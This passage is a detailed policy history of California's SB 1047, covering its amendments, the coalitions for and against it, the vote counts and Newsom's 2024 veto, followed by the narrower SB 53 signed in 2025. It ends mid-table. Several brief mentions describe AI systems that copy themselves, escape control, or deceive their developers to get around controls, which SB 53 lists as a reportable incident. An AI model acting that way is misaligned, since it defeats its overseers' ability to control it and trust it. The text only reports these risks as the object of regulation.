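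The statement was useful in Sacramento when Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill's nightmare scenarios had "no basis in reality". Committee staff replied that the industry's own leaders had publicly warned of extinction. In its letter to the committee, the Action Fund made a narrower argument. It quoted METR, a nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as saying it was no longer obvious that more capable systems would be unable to copy themselves or cause a catastrophe.

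Calvin became the main person explaining the bill to the public. He gave interviews, published an item-by-item explanation of the August amendments, and answered objections about cost. Based on conversations with people familiar with safety testing, he estimated that compliance would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training a model, or between $1 million and $9 million for a $100 million model. Hendrycks told reporters that most companies already tested their models under Biden's order and that the bill would write this testing into law. A later president could rescind the order, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

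Encode Justice, a youth organization led by Sneha Revanur, brought young activists to the effort and recruited more than 100 actors late in the campaign. Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic policy group, argued for the public cluster and for rules against price discrimination by the companies that control cloud computing.

### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered models that, in the final version, took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. The largest models whose training size was publicly known had used about 10^25 calculations, a tenth as many, so the bill covered no model that existed when Calvin gave his interview. It would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered.

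The duties concerned "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed on its own, and harms of similar severity. The developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and build in a way to shut down every copy it controlled, before training began;
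- write and follow a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangers and limit them;
- refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- send the attorney general statements of compliance and report safety incidents.

Under the bill, cloud companies would have to assess whether customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model intended to do so. Developers could not stop employees from reporting violations or dangerous models to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or punish them for doing so. A Board of Frontier Models would oversee regulations that updated the definition of a covered model. CalCompute would start only if the Legislature later funded it.

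The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. The spring version capped fines at 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

Liability depended on whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Calvin gave the example of a future open model from Meta, which lets anyone download and modify its Llama models. In his example, Meta finds in testing that the model can easily break into critical infrastructure and trains it to refuse such requests, but someone cheaply removes the safeguard and causes a catastrophe. Under SB 1047, Meta could not simply blame the user. A court would ask whether Meta had taken reasonable care to prevent a misuse it could foresee.

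This was the central dispute over open models. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user, but it cannot take back a model it has published. Opponents thought the rule would make companies stop publishing their best models. Calvin conceded that developers of open models might find it harder to show reasonable care, but thought a developer should not escape responsibility by releasing a model it knew to be dangerous. He also argued that existing negligence law could apply to such a case, which would make the bill less of a change than either side implied.

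### Ten sets of amendments

Wiener amended the bill ten times between March and August. The table shows the main changes and who requested each one or raised the objection that led to it.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI (April) | The bill's own | One shared with other AI bills | Senate committee staff |
| Covered models (June) | Over 10^26 calculations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 calculations and over $100 million | Critics worried about startups |
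| Shutdown (June) | All copies, including modified ones | Copies the developer controls | Open-source developers |
| Outside audits (by July) | "As appropriate" | Every year | Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group |
| Judging a model's safety before training (by August) | Developer decides whether it can rule out dangerous abilities | Dropped | Trade groups |
| Modified models (August) | No permanent cost threshold | Whoever spends $10 million modifying a model takes on the duties | Open-source developers |
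| Regulator (August) | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board | Anthropic, among others |
| Fines (August) | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| False statements (August) | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties | Trade groups and startup investors |
| Safety standard (August) | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Unnamed stakeholders |
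| Cloud and model prices (August) | Public, uniform prices | Dropped | Startups and large companies |
| Safety protocols (August) | Sent to the new division | Published, with redactions | Followed from dropping the division |

This account of the August changes relies mainly on Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which presents them favorably. In *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the June changes in the same terms as Calvin and calls the loss of the new agency the biggest change in August.

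Some of the original provisions were so confusing that both sides misdescribed them. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition told the Senate committee that a developer could not train a model until it had proved the model safe, and could not prove that without training it. Committee staff replied that the developer only had to decide whether it could rule out dangerous abilities. A developer that could not rule them out could still train the model under stricter safeguards. But the staff agreed that the bill used vague terms and pressed Wiener to clarify them.

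Wiener made a similar mistake in the other direction. In July he insisted that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). The spring text limited court orders and damages to cases of harm or imminent threat, but did not clearly apply that limit to fines. Anthropic, the AI company, objected to this gap, and the August amendments would have been unnecessary if Wiener had been right. Even after those amendments, the attorney general could sue before a disaster if there was an imminent threat to public safety.

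The perjury clause caused the most heated argument. Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, warned that developers might face up to four years in prison for perjury if they failed to foresee every misuse. Calvin replied that perjury means lying on purpose, and that people were telling startups too small to be covered by the bill that their founders would go to prison. The clause was later dropped, which was only a small loss for the sponsors.

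The other August concessions took more out of the bill. They removed the pricing rules, which were part of the reason Economic Security had sponsored it, and the Frontier Model Division, which would have employed experts to watch the industry full time. Wiener told KQED, in *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom during a severe budget deficit, but that he would not accept amendments that made the bill weak. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted a statement in which he said he had addressed the industry's "core concerns" but not every request.

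The August amendments to SB 1047 won over almost nobody, whereas a single round of amendments in 2015 had turned the police groups neutral on SB 178. Anthropic moved closer to support, but OpenAI declared its opposition within a week, and Calvin said the opposition seemed to grow louder as the bill got weaker. He thought many opponents saw the bill as a first step toward stopping AI development and wanted to block any regulation of models themselves. Others had said openly that amendments could not fix the bill. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that "a bad bill is better than a very bad bill", and that the law should regulate applications of AI instead of hypothetical risks.

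### The supporters

In April the committee listed 38 supporting organizations besides the three sponsors. Most were AI safety groups, student societies and small technology companies, and only one was a union, a district council of iron workers. By August the bill's supporters included the Latino Community Foundation, the software company Notion and the Service Employees International Union, one of the country's largest unions. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed the bill. The union's members worried mainly about AI copying their voices and taking their work, but Alexander notes that a later open letter from actors dealt more directly with catastrophic risk.

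The bill's scientific authority came from Hinton and Bengio, who both endorsed it in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, which Senator Scott Wiener's office published the day he introduced the bill. Hinton said it had "real teeth". The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, also supported it.

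Elon Musk, whose company xAI was developing large models, endorsed the bill in late August. Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser, and Alexander thinks he deserves much of the credit for Musk's decision. The endorsement made it harder to describe the bill as the work of people hostile to technology.

Anthropic never quite joined the coalition. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that such regulation was premature. In July the company wrote to Wiener that it could support the bill only if he removed "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules". Many people read this as opposition, but Calvin said Anthropic had been neutral and was offering its support in exchange for changes. It got a good fraction of those changes, which altered the bill substantially. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he still worried about broad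 enforcement and reporting duties (Brice 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). Alexander counts this as support, which overstates the company's position.

### The opponents

Nine trade associations opposed the bill in April, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had both taken part in earlier fights over privacy and children's data. Their objections got little attention outside the Capitol. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had argued since February that regulating frontier AI was the federal government's job, in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024).

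The public campaign against the bill began in earnest in June, after the Senate had passed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator published attacks on it, and Wiener accused them of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". According to Axios' *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024), he told reporters that some people in technology "just don't want any regulation". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Goldman that the sponsors had not expected so much opposition.

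Meta and Google opposed the bill, and in August OpenAI wrote that Congress should regulate AI and that companies might leave California. Microsoft took no position. This opposition weakened another common complaint, that large companies had designed the bill to shut out smaller rivals.

*Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a more careful argument about the $100 million threshold. Because computing costs fall quickly, one company might spend $110 million to train a model and a competitor might train an equally capable one six months later for $95 million. The law would permanently cover the first model and never cover the second. Calvin agreed that the bill would miss some dangerous models, but argued that a state law could only influence expensive projects, because a dangerous model that cost $10,000 to make would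 spread whatever the law required. This is a fair reason to have a cost threshold, but it does not answer the complaint that two equally dangerous models would face different rules.

In April, the Chamber's coalition argued that the bill was both too broad and too narrow because small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Newsom later made a similar argument in his veto message.

The academic critics included Ng, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who called the risks science fiction. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, agreed that developers should be accountable but objected that the bill treated every large model as a company's product, when some came from public institutions or groups of researchers. Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would harm smaller developers and universities. Calvin said she was wrong about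 the shutdown duty, which did not apply to open models outside the developer's control.

Several Democratic members of Congress from California then joined the opposition. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener, who disagreed with several of her claims in his August 11 reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Before the Assembly had voted on the bill, eight members urged Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Li.

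Supporters saw the opposition as a coordinated campaign. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, a supporter's account, traces the same arguments from a16z to Li, then to members of Congress and finally to Pelosi, and notes that a16z had invested in Li's startup. Commentators also pointed out that Wiener was expected to run for Pelosi's seat, possibly against her daughter. These connections are real, but repeated arguments do not prove that one person persuaded the next, and members from Silicon Valley had ordinary reasons to side with a major local industry. Whatever the cause, the opposition now included prominent members of Newsom's own party, something the trade groups could not have achieved alone.

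### The votes and the polls

The recorded votes come from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a legislative tracking service.

| Date (2024) | Where | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 21 | Senate floor | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
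| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| August 28 | Assembly floor | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Senate floor, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

Wiener's office announced different totals for the last two votes, 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, probably because members added or changed votes after the first count. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* shows that abstentions were common even when the bill passed easily. Seven senators did not vote in May, and three of the 11 members of the Assembly privacy committee did not vote in June.

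The one-sided votes in spring came before investors, large AI companies and members of Congress had organized against the bill. By August, the no votes in the Senate had risen from one to nine, although the text had become easier on developers. The bill received 48 votes in the Assembly, more than the 41 needed to pass but fewer than the 54 needed to override a veto. The 2012 location privacy bill had passed with enough votes for an override, but its veto stood.

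The sponsors also relied on polls. Wiener's office cited "overwhelming, bipartisan support", and the 80,000 Hours interviewer recalled that about three-quarters of Californians favored the bill. Opponents released a poll showing less support, but Alexander complained that its question described the bill as a giant bureaucracy that would devastate innovation. Supporters and critics then agreed on neutral wording, and a poll using it found 62% in favor and 25% against.

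The joint poll is the best evidence of public opinion, because the bill's supporters and opponents had both accepted the question. It suggests a clear majority liked the idea after hearing both sides, though a smaller one than in the polls friendlier to the bill. Probably few respondents knew much about the bill beforehand. Popularity alone had not been enough in the financial privacy fight either.

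### What the sponsors could threaten

The sponsors' best argument, like the one that had helped AB 2273, was that companies had already accepted much of what the bill required. The leading AI companies had promised the White House in 2023 to test their models and protect them from theft, and Wiener and Calvin repeatedly described the bill as making those promises binding. This was a good answer to the claim that the duties were impossible, but it was less useful against companies that preferred to keep their promises voluntary, since they could admit the inconsistency and oppose the bill without consequence.

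The companies threatened to leave California, but moving would not have been enough to escape the law. The bill covered anyone doing business in the state, so Meta would have had to move its headquarters and also stop offering its models to Californians. The threat was stronger as a warning about lost tax revenue. The R Street letter argued that the state's budget depended so heavily on capital gains that losing even a small number of AI startups would hurt, a concern for a governor facing a deficit.

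The sponsors had no ballot measure and made no public threat to file one before the Legislature voted. An initiative for the November 2024 ballot had to qualify by June 27, before the sponsors knew how strong the opposition would be. Gathering the signatures would probably have cost several million dollars. By the time Wiener made his August concessions, the next regular ballot open to an initiative was more than two years away.

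Calvin's fallback in August was to reintroduce the bill in another session. That might eventually have worn opponents down, as it did in the fight over electronic searches, but it would not have hurt them in the meantime. They could weigh SB 1047 against having no law, while Mactaggart's opponents had to weigh AB 375 against an initiative they liked much less.

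## September 2024: the veto of SB 1047 and the explanations for it

SB 1047 reached Newsom on September 9, 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and he had until the end of the month to act. Opponents had lost every vote in the Legislature, but now they had only to persuade Newsom to veto the bill.

### Three weeks of letters and calls

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other business groups had already asked for a veto on September 6. They wrote that the bill was fundamentally flawed and that amendments could not fix it. They compared its liability rules to making an engine designer automatically responsible for any dangerous car someone later built around the engine. This was an exaggeration, because the final text required only reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled. As an alternative, they suggested an executive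 order or a new bill the following year, perhaps based on federal safety standards.

About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta endorsed the bill in a letter, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). A group of Hollywood figures, including the actor Mark Hamill and the director J.J. Abrams, also wrote in support. The sponsors' press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), reported more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office that month. Meta hosted events in San Francisco to rally startups against the bill, according to the National Organization for Women's *In Dreamforce ‘stunt,’ Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*.

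The sponsors claimed the support of 77% of California voters. In the jointly worded poll, support was 62%, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in favor. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter, pointed out in the newsletter thezvi that the margin had been almost the same in that pollster's earlier survey, whose wording opponents had attacked. But since few voters had thought much about the issue, Newsom had little reason to expect they would punish him for a veto.

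Newsom discussed the bill on September 17 at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce. His interviewer was Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, who is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported that Newsom said he was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He worried about the bill's effect on California's lead in AI and, as Fortune (2024) reported, on open-source developers in particular. He described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical" and signed several on election deepfakes while on stage. On the prediction market Polymarket, the odds that SB 1047 would become law fell from 46% to 20% that day.

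Newsom had watched two AI experts argue about the bill backstage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he said that with a bill like this the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was".

### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday, September 29. In his message to the Senate, he objected to the bill's method but agreed with Wiener on several points. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that the state might have to regulate alone if Congress did not. He was rejecting the business groups' argument that the subject should be left to the federal government.

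Newsom objected first to the use of cost and computing power to decide which models the law covered, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), partly addresses this by requiring a state agency to update the computing threshold by 2027 and every year after that, so that the law would continue to cover models posing a significant risk. But the agency could not change the $100 million cost threshold, which would only rise with inflation. A dangerous model that cost less than that would still have escaped most of the bill. The one exception was a provision letting employees of a covered developer report any dangerous model, including a small one.

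Newsom concluded that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it focused on large models. This is a prediction about public opinion, so it cannot be checked against the bill's text. It also fits poorly with his remarks 12 days earlier, since covering smaller models would have put more open-source developers under the law. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* called the reasoning a surprise, although the veto itself was not. Mowshowitz and Alexander both thought it absurd to suppose that Newsom would have signed a stricter bill. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attributed to one of his sources the more charitable reading that Newsom wanted to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models.

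Newsom's complaint about deployment supports that reading. He wrote that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The duties did attach to the model rather than its use, but they fell mainly on the developer. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties. Rules about use can work for a hospital or a bank, which the state can inspect. Alexander objected that they cannot work for a terrorist group that modifies a downloaded model, and the bill was meant to prevent that kind of misuse.

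Newsom's last objection was that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He contrasted it with the work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was writing guidance on national security risks. But SB 1047 told developers to consider the institute's guidance, and it required the state's own guidance and auditing rules to be consistent with it. His objection was stronger against the starting threshold, because nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^26 calculations, although the bill told the agency to revise the number based on which models were found likely to cause critical harm.

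Newsom left out most of the business groups' other complaints, including those about liability, the shutdown requirement and cloud companies' checks on their customers. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, answered the liability complaint as Calvin had, by pointing to the duty of care that negligence law already imposes.

Wiener replied that the criticisms contradicted each other, since the bill supposedly "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" because leading AI researchers had helped to craft it. That appeals to the researchers' authority and does not answer the point about the threshold. Wiener was more persuasive about timing, saying that he would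 have welcomed the governor's input while he could still change the bill. Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks that same weekend and said he had offered amendments that the other side did not accept, but he mentioned no such offer on SB 1047.

Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund called the veto a "dangerous gamble" with public safety. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry".

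### Company and investor pressure

Newsom heard from the industry. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to the governor, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, written by a critic of the veto. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, though that money also covered dozens of other policies and the period ended before the public campaign peaked. Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, was among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall.

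Newsom's record on other technology bills gives mixed support to the idea that this pressure decided the veto. Donations and lobbyists got the companies his attention, but not always the result they wanted. He often sided with them, as when he twice vetoed the Teamsters union's proposal to require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, and when he took part in a deal that replaced a bill to make Google and Meta pay news publishers. But in the same month as the SB 1047 veto, he signed SB 976, which limits addictive social media feeds for minors, over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. He had also signed AB 2273 and was angry at technology executives when NetChoice sued over it.

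A related explanation is that the state depends on the industry's taxes. In *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024), Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, said Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organized opposition from the industry behind the biggest swings in the state's income tax revenue. This would explain why he was tougher on social media feeds than on AI development, where he saw the state's next boom. The explanation also fits events in other states. Pluribus News reported that Colorado's governor signed an AI bill reluctantly in 2024 and that Connecticut's effectively killed a similar one by threatening a veto. Both were Democrats friendly to the industry, and neither faced San Francisco's political rivalries.

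### Prominent Democrats and national ambitions

Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Newsom and the Assembly speaker, and before a key vote she personally urged state legislators to reject the bill. Nancy Pelosi, who is close to Newsom, praised him less than an hour after the veto. Their opposition made it easier for a Democratic governor to reject a bill that most Democratic legislators had supported.

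Newsom's reasons for the veto differed from those of Pelosi and other opponents of the bill, which is some evidence that he did not veto it mainly to please them. Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", while he had complained that the bill left small models out. He also rejected the argument for leaving the matter to Congress. This evidence is not conclusive, because a politician doing a favor may prefer to give other reasons. Newsom had also been warning against over-regulating AI since earlier that year, and probably needed little persuading.

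Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that it would be "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run for president to anger technology donors. But in September 2024 Vice President Kamala Harris, another California Democrat, was the party's nominee, and a Harris victory would probably have kept Newsom out of the 2028 race. Signing a bill that most voters in both parties liked could also have helped a presidential candidate. Ambition explains the veto only if Newsom thought that donors, but not voters, would remember it. That would have been a reasonable expectation on an obscure issue, but there is no direct evidence that he held it.

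### Design and the novelty of the harm

Another possible explanation is that Newsom meant what he wrote. The threshold had real weaknesses, which critics with no stake in the industry had pointed out. The main evidence against this explanation is that his office is not reported to have tried to fix the bill during seven months and ten rounds of amendments.

Mowshowitz used stock prices to test how much damage the bill would have done. Nvidia and the other large technology stocks barely moved on September 17, when a veto became much more likely, or on September 30, the first trading day after the veto. This is decent evidence that investors did not expect SB 1047 to cripple the AI industry, but poor evidence about startups and universities, which have no traded shares and were the subject of most of the warnings.

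The novelty of the harm better explains which bills Newsom signed that season. If he was reluctant to regulate dangers that had not yet appeared, he would be expected to sign bills about familiar harms and reject the one about future catastrophes, which is roughly what he did. Deepfakes had already embarrassed politicians and humiliated private individuals, but no AI model had caused a mass-casualty attack. Privacy advocates in 2018 could point to Cambridge Analytica, while the sponsors of SB 1047 had only forecasts and test results.

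SB 896, which Newsom signed on the day of the veto, is partial evidence against this explanation. It orders the state's emergency services office to assess how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including through mass-casualty events. Newsom was evidently willing to have officials study speculative dangers, but he refused to make companies act on them.

Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce are probably a better guide to his thinking than the veto message, because he made them before he had a decision to defend. He stressed the state's lead in AI and the difference between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. Published accounts of that interview do not include the veto message's argument about small models and a false sense of security. Industry pressure and the novelty of the danger are hard to separate as explanations, since a governor worried about losing an industry will want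 stronger proof before regulating it.

### The sponsor

Opponents of the bill tried to make the CAIS Action Fund an issue. From the New World, a newsletter whose writer ran a group opposed to the bill, described the Center for AI Safety as linked to the effective altruism donors Sam Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Effective altruism is a movement to find the most efficient ways of doing good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, had been convicted of fraud the year before.

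The Action Fund also lacked the local chapters and dues-paying members that unions and retirees' groups use to pressure a governor. Alexander thought the bill's supporters lost because opponents like Conway had spent decades building political influence, while the AI safety movement was too new to have done the same.

There is little evidence that a lack of members caused the veto. By September the bill's supporters included the Service Employees International Union, the state labor federation and the National Organization for Women, and Newsom still vetoed it. He also vetoed the trucking bill, whose sponsor was one of the country's most powerful unions. But most of the organizations that joined the SB 1047 campaign late had other priorities, so their support did not mean that their members would hold the veto against him. There is even less evidence that the bill's connection to effective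 altruism mattered. Newsom did not mention it in his message, and the Legislature passed the bill even though opponents were already publicizing the connection.

### Newsom's choice and Brown's

Jerry Brown had much less freedom when AB 375 reached him on June 28, 2018. If he had not signed it that day, Mactaggart's stricter initiative would have stayed on the November ballot, so even the companies most affected wanted him to sign. Brown could not promise a better bill the next year, since by then the initiative might already be law.

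Newsom's veto left California's existing law in place, which was what the opponents of SB 1047 preferred. The Legislature was very unlikely to override him, and the bill's sponsors had no measure on the ballot. The veto brought him some bad publicity and angered a senator, but signing the bill would have set him against companies, investors and members of Congress from his own party.

Brown was also about to leave office, so he needed donors less than Newsom did, and AB 375 had passed without a no vote. No one can know whether Brown would have signed AB 375 without the initiative, although he had vetoed three bills on electronic privacy. Still, the initiative had changed what the industry asked of the governor, which letters and polling did not do in 2024.

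### The other bills and the expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom's office announced that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, although the list in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) contains 18. Several punish or restrict deepfakes in pornography and elections. Others require AI developers to publish information about their training data, make large AI systems mark the content they generate, and protect performers from contracts that sign away digital copies of their voices. AB 2885 set a uniform legal definition of AI, and AB 1008 clarified that the CCPA covers personal information stored in AI systems.

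Most of these bills had a narrow subject and an identifiable victim, but not all of them were light regulation. Mowshowitz thought the training data bill, AB 2013, could cause developers serious trouble because they would have to disclose whether their data included copyrighted material. Alexander noted that a court had quickly struck down one of the deepfake laws as unconstitutional.

Newsom also announced that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, would help the state write "workable guardrails" for AI. They were to provide the empirical analysis that he had found missing from SB 1047. Olle thought it ironic to give the job to people who had been "very outspoken" against such guardrails. This was true of Li, who had campaigned against the bill and ran an AI startup. Li answered that if running a startup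 was a conflict of interest, the large companies that already had the biggest say in technology policy had one too. On September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced that Newsom had signed a frontier AI law that built on the group's report.

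## 2025: SB 53, a narrower AI safety law

The experts Newsom appointed on the day of the veto spent almost nine months on their report. Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on their advice, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Several states had considered bills on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose president helped lead the expert group, described SB 53 as the first to become law.

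### The governor's expert group

Li, Chayes and Cuéllar led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. It released a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on June 17, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, endorsed no particular bill. Under their "trust but verify" approach, the state would let companies design their own safety practices, since the companies know most about their models, but would make them disclose enough for others to check. As a warning, they cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

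Much of the group's advice went into SB 53. The group wanted developers to explain publicly which risks they had found and what they were doing about them. Developers would have to report serious incidents, while users could do so voluntarily. The group suggested that whistleblower protection might also cover dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy. It wanted lawmakers to be able to change the threshold that decides which models a law covers, including what the threshold measures. It also favored outside evaluation of safety practices and warned against deciding coverage by a company's size. The final bill departed from the report on both points.

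The report was also relevant to Newsom's distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. The group wrote that evidence of models helping novices with weapons of mass destruction, and of models escaping control, had grown even since the March draft. The group based this partly on the companies' own test results.

### From whistleblowers to safety plans

In the spring of 2025, SB 53 contained only two pieces of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster CalCompute. Opponents of the vetoed bill had mostly objected to its other parts. The Senate passed this version of SB 53 on May 28 by 37 votes to 0, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025).

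On July 9, three weeks after the final report, Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a safety bill. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published by his office, presented the amended bill as based on the group's recommendations. The largest developers would have to publish their safety plans and test results and report serious incidents to the attorney general. The timing was also partly due to the U.S. Senate, which had just dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, had organized five open letters against the ban (Encode AI, 2025).

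A week later the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill with changes listed in its July 16 analysis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Developers would have to hire outside auditors every year from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. They would also have to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, although the bill did not require that ability. To spare startups, the committee exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue.

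### The September cuts

On September 5, a week before the final votes, Wiener amended the bill again and removed much of this. In its analysis for a September 11 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) attributed the changes to opponents' concerns. The new version:

- removed the audits and the shutdown disclosure;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
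- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- replaced the attorney general's power to change which companies the law covers with annual advice from the Department of Technology;
- kept companies' assessments of risks from their internal use of AI out of public view;
- narrowed the incidents that companies must report.

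One change since July, however, broadened the definition of a catastrophe, lowering the threshold from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blamed the cuts on lobbying by the technology industry. The governor's office may have wanted some of them too. Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025). A year earlier, Wiener had complained that the governor gave no input on SB 1047 while it could still be changed.

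### What the law requires

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it takes, whether outsiders check those precautions, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company chooses the precautions, but the law requires it to follow them. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, although the company can later weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change.

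When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need only report basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. In addition, they must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling access to it.

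Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

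The whistleblower section protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. They may report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, and large companies must provide an anonymous internal channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argued that late amendments left too few people eligible. Other employees still have California's general protection for reporting violations of law, but it does not cover reports of dangers that break no rule.

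Only the attorney general can enforce the safety rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer does not face them for failing to report an incident.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| Provision | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed | Result |
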